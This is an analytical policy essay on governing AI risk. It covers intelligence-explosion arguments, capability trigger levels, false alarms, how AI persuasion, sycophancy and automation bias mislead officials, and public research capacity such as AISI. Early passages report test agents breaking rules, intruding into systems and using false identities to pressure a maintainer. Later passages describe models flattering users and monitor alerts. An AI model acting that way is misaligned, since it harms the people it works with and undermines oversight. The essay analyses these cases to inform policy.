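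AISI's figures are a poor guide to how often agents will misbehave elsewhere. Nine of the ten affected runs came from one model, Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. Most of the actions belonged to one continuous effort by a single agent, which left instructions that later agents picked up, so the runs were not independent. Some of the tasks contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI also could not tell when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

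All these models were working under test or internal conditions, so the cases are weak evidence about the public versions. They are stronger evidence about the danger from models that companies use internally, which run with fewer safeguards and which governments rarely see. The cases provide no evidence about biological attacks or concentration of power, so a government needs other sources for those risks.

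### The dispute over how bad it could get

Chan and colleagues make the best-known recent case for very large risks. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. They are concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research, produce better AI systems and make years of progress in months. By Anthropic's count, which the paper cites, the share of the company's research and development that AI carried out with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

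Whether such a process would speed up or fade depends on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further advance is harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the larger workforce more than makes up for the added difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

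The paper acknowledges that those are large conditions. Experiments may need more compute than companies have, useful data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and training runs can take three months or more. The estimates of r also rest on limited data. The paper's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on the value of r, is that if an explosion is possible at all, governments would have to prepare before it starts, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow afterwards. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress, has moved in the same direction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. His change of mind deserves attention because he is well informed, but it is still an opinion.

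The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led and the British government published, draws on a much larger group of experts and is more reserved. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Its most persuasive argument is that evidence about new risks arrives more slowly than new capabilities, so a government that waits for proof may act too late, while one that acts early may be stuck with a useless rule.

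Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubt that the current approach leads to superhuman AI. Marcus has long argued that language models fail on problems unlike those in their training data, and LeCun has argued that text alone teaches a system too little about the physical world to plan well in it. Experts at a July 2025 workshop were similarly divided. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see AI's role in AI research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

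The sceptics' best argument is that AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer at once, as in programming and mathematics. Most of what gives people power over the world can't be checked that way. Chan and colleagues concede that fields such as biology may need slower and more expensive feedback from real experiments. This is a good reason to doubt the shortest timelines, but it is less reassuring about misuse and accidents, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a general understanding of the physical world. Marcus, one of the sceptics, has called for regulation for years.

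The Trump administration accepts that AI causes harm but doesn't want to slow it down. According to MeriTalk, Clayton says developers must answer for what their products do, tell the government promptly and help the victims repair their systems, without "holding people back". This approach suits the known incidents of 2026, each of which had an identifiable company behind it that could pay for repairs. It also avoids the delay to new medicines and other benefits that a general slowdown would cause. It works for harms that somebody can repair, but holding the developer responsible after a pandemic, or an intrusion that no one can stop, would be too late.

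Much of this disagreement is about facts that companies could supply, such as how much computing power their experiments need and which research tasks their agents still fail at. Chan and colleagues' first recommendation is therefore access to this information.

### Deciding while experts disagree

Expected loss is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A sceptical adviser puts the chance at 0.01% a year and a worried one at 1%, so the expected annual loss is $100 million or $10 billion. A measure that halves the risk is worth $50 million a year by the sceptical estimate and $5 billion by the worried one. If the measure costs $40 million a year, a minister can adopt it without deciding who is right. If it costs $2 billion a year, it is worth adopting only if the annual chance of disaster exceeds 0.4%, so the minister has to judge whether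 the risk is that high.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 "low-regret" recommendations. Low-regret measures are worth having even if the feared event never happens. A long halt to AI training would not meet that standard, but better network security in hospitals clearly would, because criminals already attack hospitals.

The method fails when severity has no upper limit. If human extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a one-in-a-billion chance appears to justify any expense, and anyone with a frightening scenario could argue for the whole budget. A written threat model, which lists the steps leading to the harm, gives some protection. Officials can check which steps have already occurred, which ones tests have made more plausible and which are only speculation, and spend more as evidence emerges for later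 steps.

Reversibility can matter as much as expected loss. A developer can release a model two weeks late and lose some revenue, but it can't recall published weights. When two choices look equally good, it makes sense to prefer the one a later government can undo. This doesn't always favour caution, because deaths caused by delaying a treatment are also irreversible, and a large, established regulator is hard to abolish. A restriction that expires unless ministers renew it is easier to reverse than a permanent one.

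There is a longer dispute over how much evidence a government needs before it regulates. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and colleagues argued that scientific understanding of AI's risks should guide policy. They proposed research into those risks, more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harm after release. The case for this is strong, because rules based on guesses can burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones, and each failed rule reduces support for the next proposal.

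*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of proof can become a reason never to act. Tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. The paper also argues that the available evidence isn't neutral, because companies decide what to study and publish. It recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to register models, report incidents and admit outside auditors.

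Both sides want more disclosure, so they are closer than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree about what to do when evidence is missing because no one was required to collect it. The Medicare case supports Casper and colleagues here, since Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI chose to search its old records and disclose what it found. The Fable 5 order in June is a better example for the other side, because officials withdrew a product over an ability that, by Anthropic's account, weaker models also had. It is reasonable to require little proof before imposing reporting duties and much more before imposing bans.

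### Trigger levels

A trigger level is a measured capability or event, fixed in advance, at which a government takes a stated action. If ministers agree on one before a crisis, they don't have to argue about principles during it, and companies know what to expect. The trigger has to be well below the dangerous level, because capabilities keep growing while the government responds.

Suppose a response takes 9 months and the measured capability doubles every 4 months. The capability then doubles 9/4 = 2.25 times before the response is ready, which means that it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 2.25, or about 4.8. To stay below the dangerous level until then, it must start at no more than 1/4.8 of that level, so the trigger must stand at about 21%. The same calculation with other figures gives:

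| Response time | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 59% | 50% |
| 9 months | 46% | 21% | 13% |
| 18 months | 21% | 4% | 2% |

Response time starts when a model reaches the trigger, even if the minister hears about it later. A nine-month response might consist of two months until the next scheduled test, one to confirm the result, two to decide and four for hospitals and utilities to strengthen their systems. If the developer uses the model internally for three months before anyone tests it, the total is 12 months and the trigger falls to 12.5%. Quicker repairs raise the trigger again. According to The Tribune, Narayan said that a British monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight.

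The calculation needs a metric that can keep doubling, such as a time horizon, rather than a success rate, which stops at 100%. Suppose that, under a threat model, the danger begins when AI can complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The trigger would then be 8.4 hours. The rule would also have to specify the computing budget and the harness, because both affect the measured horizon. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview in May was well above 8.4 hours, though METR's tasks include other kinds of software work. A government that adopted this trigger today might well find that models had already passed it. It would then have to act at once and look for measures that take less than nine months.

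Doubling times may also change. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI that builds AI may make capabilities advance faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. If progress became ten times faster and the doubling time fell from 4 months to 12 days, the capability would double more than 22 times in nine months, and no practical trigger could be set low enough to give a government time to act. A second trigger should therefore be based on the acceleration itself, measured for example by the share of a developer's research that agents complete with little supervision. It would have to take effect while progress was still slow enough for a government to keep up.

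### False alarms

A lower trigger gives more warning but also goes off more often for harmless models. Suppose one in 50 tested models is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Even though the test sounds accurate, only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, are correct.

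Even when only 27% of alarms are correct, a response can be worthwhile if it is cheap. A delay that costs $500 million pays for itself if it prevents a loss of more than about $1.9 billion each time the alarm is correct. Requiring a second test with the same error rates to confirm each alarm would raise the share of correct alarms to about 87%, but would catch only 16 of the 20 dangerous models. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors, but two teams that use the same tasks and the same harness will tend to make the same mistakes.

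A government could also respond in stages. At 21% of the dangerous level, it could order closer testing and start repairs that are useful in any case. With a four-month doubling time, a second trigger at 50% still leaves four months to put an already drafted restriction into effect. False alarms at the lower level then cause little disruption, and officials have less reason to start ignoring alarms.

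OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its own systems after the July break-in. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is sensible for a training run, which the company can restart the next day. But if a government applied the same rule to a model that hospitals depend on, it could cause the harm it wanted to prevent. It should require stronger evidence before pausing such a model, or first make sure that the hospitals can manage without it.

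## How people, including educated users and officials, are misled by AI

The officials who set trigger levels and respond to alarms also use AI systems, which can mislead them even when nobody intends it. People are vulnerable in five ways. An AI system's arguments can persuade them to change their minds. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, can convince them that their existing views are right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have corrected it. Through overreliance, people can lose skills they no longer practise. Emotional attachment can make them reluctant to doubt a system or give it up.

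A minister who asks a chatbot whether a planned ban will work may face several of these five problems at once. The wording of the question shows which answer the minister hopes for, and the reply may be so well written that nobody checks it. Distinguishing the problems is still useful because a second opinion can expose flattery but can't restore a lost skill.

### Persuasion

The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders comes from AISI and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group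 chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

AI moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders, even though the best persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
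| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers slowed it down by limiting it to about 50 words per message and adding a typing delay of about 90 seconds.

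This suggests that AI persuades mainly through the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

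An earlier study of 76,977 people and 19 models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had similar findings. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A government that monitors only the largest models could therefore miss a smaller one trained to persuade.

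The effect extended to money in the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by less than 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore a weak way to change a country's politics, but it may still influence a decision that a minister signs the same afternoon. The study also didn't test what happens when someone talks to the same system every day. Its participants were paid to hold a long conversation with a stranger, and many unpaid people would stop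 reading.

### Flattery

In post-training, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. People like to hear that they are right, so this can teach a model to agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The Decoder reports an example in which someone asked whether it was acceptable to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-rated human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

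The researchers also collected posts from a forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a quarrel. When readers had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that someone is in the right. If a person has an even chance of being right, and we generously assume that the models side with everyone who is, their approval raises that chance from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.51), or about 66%. Approval from an adviser who sided with only one in ten of those in the wrong would raise it to 91%.

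Flattery also affects what people intend to do. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more candid model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, it made no significant difference whether participants believed the flattering advice came from a person or an AI. Participants gave these ratings just after one conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer that removes the flattery may lose customers.

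### Accepting the output

Good writing used to be a reasonable sign that the writer had taken care over the content. A language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, because it learned to produce plausible text and only partly learned which statements are true. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) similarly describes how students mistake material that is easy to read for material they have understood.

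In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their study used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People with access consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when its answer was wrong they followed it about 80% of the time.

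| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Assistant gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

These figures also show why people rely on AI. If the assistant is right on a share p of the puzzles, the expected score is 31.5 + 39.5p per cent, which exceeds 45.8% once p is above 0.36. The assistant was wrong about half the time and still slightly improved the average score. But people couldn't tell which answers to reject, and access to the assistant raised their confidence from 65% to 77%. In a ministry, analysts who consult the same assistant may also all repeat the same mistake, which makes them less able to correct one another than analysts who work alone and tend to make different mistakes.

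Doctors make a similar mistake in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, while the other group's included deliberate and clinically significant errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Under the trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group a doctor was in.

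The trial was small, and every doctor in it had taken the 20-hour training course. It shows that AI can still mislead doctors after this training, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

### Lost skill and attachment

The harm from overreliance appears when the system is unavailable or wrong. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Bastani and others in which students did 48% better at mathematics with ChatGPT. In a later exam, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Shaw and Nave cite a study by Budzyń and others, which found that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI in endoscopy can become worse at diagnosis without it. The cause is lack of practice. How quickly this would affect an intelligence analyst or a policy adviser is unknown, since neither study looked at that kind of work.

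Attachment has the thinnest evidence of the five. A chatbot is always available, responds patiently and can draw on earlier conversations, so some people come to treat it as a friend. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users (about 1.2 million people) showed heightened emotional attachment to it, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures rely on the company's own classifications and don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because people who are already unwell also use it.

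If a government ever has to withdraw a model, users' attachment to it could make that harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

### Does education protect people?

Many officials assume that warnings about being misled by AI apply to other people, because they believe educated users know what the systems can't do, check the output, and notice when something is influencing them.

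In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York court case, a lawyer submitted a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and he later told the court that he hadn't known it could make them up. Most lawyers now know that it can, but people who know an AI's limits in general still can't tell from that which of its answers are wrong.

Fernandes and colleagues tested how accurately people judge their own performance when using AI. They asked 246 Americans, two-thirds of whom had a university degree, to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test using ChatGPT. Participants got 13 right on average, about three more than a comparison group without AI, but believed they had got 16.5. Even the best group, who solved 16, thought they had solved nearly 18. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged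 their own results less accurately, but this is a correlation, and confident people may just describe themselves as knowledgeable. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the published version of the study had about 500 participants, and the researchers promised them extra pay for assessing themselves accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's account of the study that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with the systems.

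People whose profession requires them to check their work have also failed to catch AI errors. In October 2025, two American federal judges told a Senate committee chairman that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that then had to be withdrawn. The same month, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. In each case, someone could have found the errors in minutes by looking up the sources. These cases show that several layers of qualified readers can all assume that somebody else has checked. How often this happens is unclear, because no one knows how many professionals do check.

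The persuasion experiments give little reason to expect that people will notice AI's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 groups they examined. Its lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked regardless of demographic traits or experience with AI. It worked better on people who considered their adviser objective, and officials might see a chatbot that way because it has no career or political party.

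Some abilities seem to protect people. In the first puzzle experiment, participants with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often. For someone who would otherwise accept it 80% of the time, a score one standard deviation higher corresponded to accepting it about 48% of the time. Shaw and Nave didn't find this effect in their second experiment, but trust in AI predicted acceptance in both.

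Training users has had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson in AI literacy helped students better manage their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint in which a short lesson failed to reduce reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Warning labels look even less effective. In research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, telling readers that AI wrote a message didn't make it less persuasive.

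Feedback worked better than either. In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half the participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This group still accepted most of the assistant's wrong answers, but it rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the other group. It also followed correct advice slightly more often, so the participants were more discerning, not just more suspicious.

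AI can improve people's judgement. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a model argue with people who believed conspiracy theories, using evidence against the specific reasons each person gave. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. In 2026, however, Costello and others reported that language models could talk people into conspiracy beliefs. The same ability serves both purposes, so the result depends on what whoever controls the model wants and on whether the model's claims are true.

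Expertise protects people from being misled by AI only when it gives them their own way to test an answer and they take the time to use it. A tax lawyer can check answers about tax law but has hardly any advantage when asking about viruses, and senior officials spend much of their time on subjects outside their training.

### When officials use AI

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion. This can be useful, especially for a minister whose staff all belong to the same party. But a chatbot can't be held accountable for agreeing with a bad idea, which is one reason a human adviser might object. A minister who types "why is this the right policy?" will probably get a good list of reasons. If the conversation is private, no civil servant can correct the list.

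The minister also depends on the company that runs the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could choose which positions their models promote. That would be a serious conflict of interest if the minister were deciding whether to regulate the company.

Analysts face a different problem, because the worst fault in an AI summary may be something it leaves out. If a summary of 200 incident reports omits the one near-miss that mattered, a supervisor who reads 20 of the reports at random has only a 10% chance of reading that one. Random checks measure the average quality of the summary but will usually miss a single serious omission. A second analyst would help more by searching the reports for particular dangers, such as stolen credentials or disabled monitoring, before seeing the summary.

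Evaluators may spend months with one system, and some will grow fond of it. No trial has measured how such fondness affects official evaluations. The flattery experiments give some reason for concern, since people trusted the agreeable model more after one conversation. Fixed scoring criteria offer some protection, but affection can much more easily bias a report on whether a model is honest or cooperative. An agency can remove the model's name from transcripts before a second person grades them. It can also have someone who has never worked with the model write the final assessment.

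Outsiders can use AI to deceive officials. In the summer of 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted at least three foreign ministers. Long deceptions used to need a skilled person for each target, but one operator with AI can now correspond with hundreds of officials. Officials can't rely on noticing a false tone, since participants in the experiments were bad at spotting false claims. They can call back on a number they already have, and they can judge a request by its content, as the software maintainer did when AISI's test agent used false identities to apply pressure.

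### The Chancellor Trap

Although each of these errors affects one person or decision, *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that together they could leave a government formally in charge but no longer governing. The paper separates the right to decide from the practical capacity to handle the information on which a decision depends. The danger is that ministers keep the right to decide while that capacity moves to the AI systems that select their documents and write their drafts.

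Three episodes from imperial China illustrate the argument. In the Qin dynasty, a powerful chancellor presented a deer at court, called it a horse and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. After that, nobody told the emperor the truth. Under the Tang, palace messengers gained control over which reports reached the emperor first. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all decisions for himself, but he and his successors couldn't read everything. Secretaries began to attach a proposed answer to each petition, and the emperors usually approved it.

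Niu matches each episode to a part of modern AI. Training that rewards agreement makes a model less likely to give unwelcome answers, search software determines which documents the user sees, and the model's draft becomes the default decision. Approving a polished draft takes seconds, while rejecting it means going back to the sources and starting again. Overruling the system is also a personal risk, because an official who does so and is wrong takes the blame alone, while one who follows it can point to its good record.

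The Ming comparison is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone plotting. The secretaries gained influence because of the emperor's workload, and a chatbot could do the same without having any aims. The Qin comparison is weaker, since the chancellor silenced people through fear. A minister can also ask a rival chatbot or call an expert, which an emperor surrounded by one chancellor's allies couldn't easily do.

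As modern evidence, Niu describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Case officers could in theory review each file, but in practice they could hardly overturn the label. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 found an "unprecedented injustice". The officials kept their authority but stopped using it. However, the algorithm was much simpler than a language model, and harsh enforcement rules also caused much of the harm.

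Niu also finds that, between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu interprets this as a sign that efficient administrations absorb failures internally, so the public hears about fewer of them. But competent governments may have fewer failures in the first place, and the records also depend on what journalists and researchers notice. Niu presents the comparison as a limited test of plausibility, not as a measure of safety. It also doesn't measure how often officials approve AI drafts without reading them, so the central mechanism remains untested.

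The argument is still useful as a warning about what to measure. A ministry could track the share of AI drafts that officials change or reject. If that share falls towards zero, either the drafts have become excellent or people have stopped reading them, and checking a few dozen drafts by hand would show which.

### What a government can do

The easiest safeguard is to have officials write down their own judgement before they consult AI. They can then compare it with the AI's answer, and later readers can see what changed their minds. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that made people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, but that people liked the most effective designs least. A ministry should therefore require this step only for important decisions, such as whether to restrict a model.

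Second opinions help only if they are independent. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of errors will get past both. If both start from the same AI summary, the figure could stay close to 40%. Asking another company's model may help less than it appears to, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A human expert who reads the original documents is slower but much more likely to make different mistakes.

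A log of AI use can record the question, the exact model, the answer and what the official did with it. Investigators could find out whether a bad decision began with a leading question or a false claim, and technicians could trace every document that contained the same error. But the logs would be valuable to foreign spies, and officials who fear embarrassment may turn to private accounts that leave no official record. Restricting who can read the logs reduces both problems, as does providing an official tool at least as good as the one on people's phones.

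Seeded-error tests put known mistakes into AI-written material to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 30 real ones, there were probably about 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, of which 20 remain. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is rough, and the number remaining could plausibly be from 7 to 53. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the document goes to a minister. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives the method good support, because feedback doubled the rejection of wrong answers, and reviewers get the same kind of feedback when they learn at once what they missed.

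Planted errors have to be as hard to find as real ones. If a department plants only fictitious court cases, it won't learn whether its staff would notice a slanted summary or a missing report. It also needs a separate test of how well analysts work without AI. They could write one briefing in ten unaided, which would keep them in practice and show their managers whether their unaided work was getting worse.

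## Research capacity inside the state

Even analysts who can work without AI have to rely on a developer's account of what its models do unless someone in government can test those models. Research capacity is a state's ability to produce findings about AI, and to check other people's, without relying on the developer. Buying AI services does not provide this ability. A tax office with 10,000 chatbot licences may work faster, but the licences won't help it find out whether the next model could break into its records.

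In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory may do excellent science, but it would be badly placed to report that these models help people make pathogens, because the companies could be supplying most of its resources.

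Research capacity depends on skilled people, compute, secure facilities, access to models, evaluation science (the study of how to test well) and research on making systems safer. A shortage of one can waste the others. Specialists without enough compute have to stop their tests early, and without a secure facility they can't use classified knowledge of weapons. Classified computing is especially scarce. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of no one else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. Commercial data centres built that year often had tens of thousands of the same chips.

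### AISI and CAISSI compared

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £60 million planned for 2026/27 (about $80 million) | $10 million, or about $15 million with a federal loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | 20 to 30 full-time employees |
| Highest ordinary pay | £145,000 (about $195,000) | $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses |
| Compute | Priority access to a public programme worth over £1.5 billion | Takes up a large share of a small budget |
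| Publications in 2026 | Many test results and methods, though it keeps much private | No model assessments since June |

AISI's funding of £66 million is for 2025/26 only, although AISI and newspapers present it as an annual figure. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million for each of the following four years to "maintain current operations", a 9% cut before inflation. The October budget then added £120 million. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise AISI's annual budget to £100 million.

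CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* in July. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years to that annual figure, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts AISI's budget at eight times CAISI's. The ratios probably differ because Transformer's includes the loan and uses AISI's older budget. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

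AISI's funding has paid for a team that can work quickly on unreleased models. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos in April, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has also built Inspect, testing software that anyone can use for free. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISSI found, as Transformer notes. This may understate CAISSI's work, since the companies choose what to list and some of its findings may be classified.

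The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models, although AISI describes its access to companies' development approaches as "privileged". Both could be true if developers discuss their safety methods but keep their training methods secret. AISI also can't afford to train a frontier model to study how dangerous behaviour arises. Its £60 million would pay for about 19 hours of Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceXAI at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month.

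### Public money for safety research

Because testers can find a fault without knowing how to repair it, AISI also works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as intended, and on control, which means keeping a system in check even if its aims are somewhat wrong. It has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including overheads, £15 million would pay for about 33 researchers for three years.

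AISI's Challenge Fund supports work on preventing misuse, keeping humans in charge of autonomous systems and making society more resilient, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its Alignment Project combines money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told Greenberg of the news site Digit that the project offers researchers compute as well as funding. The compute matters because few university groups can afford to run experiments on large models.

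The argument for public funding is that companies spend too little on research that helps their rivals as much as themselves, and have even less reason to fund work that might show a product should be delayed. The argument against is that the best models, and many of the best researchers, are inside the companies, so outsiders may solve problems that no longer exist in the newest systems. That risk is a reason to negotiate model access for grant holders. When companies contribute to a joint fund, the public body should still choose the projects and guarantee the right to publish.

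### Who should do the work

A government can use outside researchers as well as its own staff. In-house staff suit work that is urgent or secret, or that leads directly to a decision. They can drop a research project on the day a dangerous model appears, which a university group with a three-year grant usually can't.

National laboratories already have guarded sites, supercomputers and scientists with security clearance. This is one reason some American legislators have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The laboratories are well placed to judge a model's advice about weapons, but have less of an advantage in testing whether a chatbot flatters its users.

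Universities are a good place to develop new methods. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older tests of AI agents measured only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight, and so missed serious mistakes along the way. Once academics publish a better method, other researchers can check and improve it. But academics need to publish, so they are a poor choice for classified work.

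Contracted evaluators can supply rare skills within weeks. If the government hires them, the developer can't dismiss them, but they may still hope for work from the developer next year. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint therefore prefers AISI, which has no commercial conflicts of interest, and raises questions about METR's independence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the columnist that he wants a range of evaluators, including AISI. With several evaluators, one is also more likely to notice what another missed.

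The government needs enough staff to check test results, whoever runs the tests. Suppose a contractor reports the results of 200 tasks and one result in ten is wrong. If officials rerun 20 tasks chosen at random, they have a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one error. They can do this only if the contract gives them the transcripts, the test software and access to the same version of the model.

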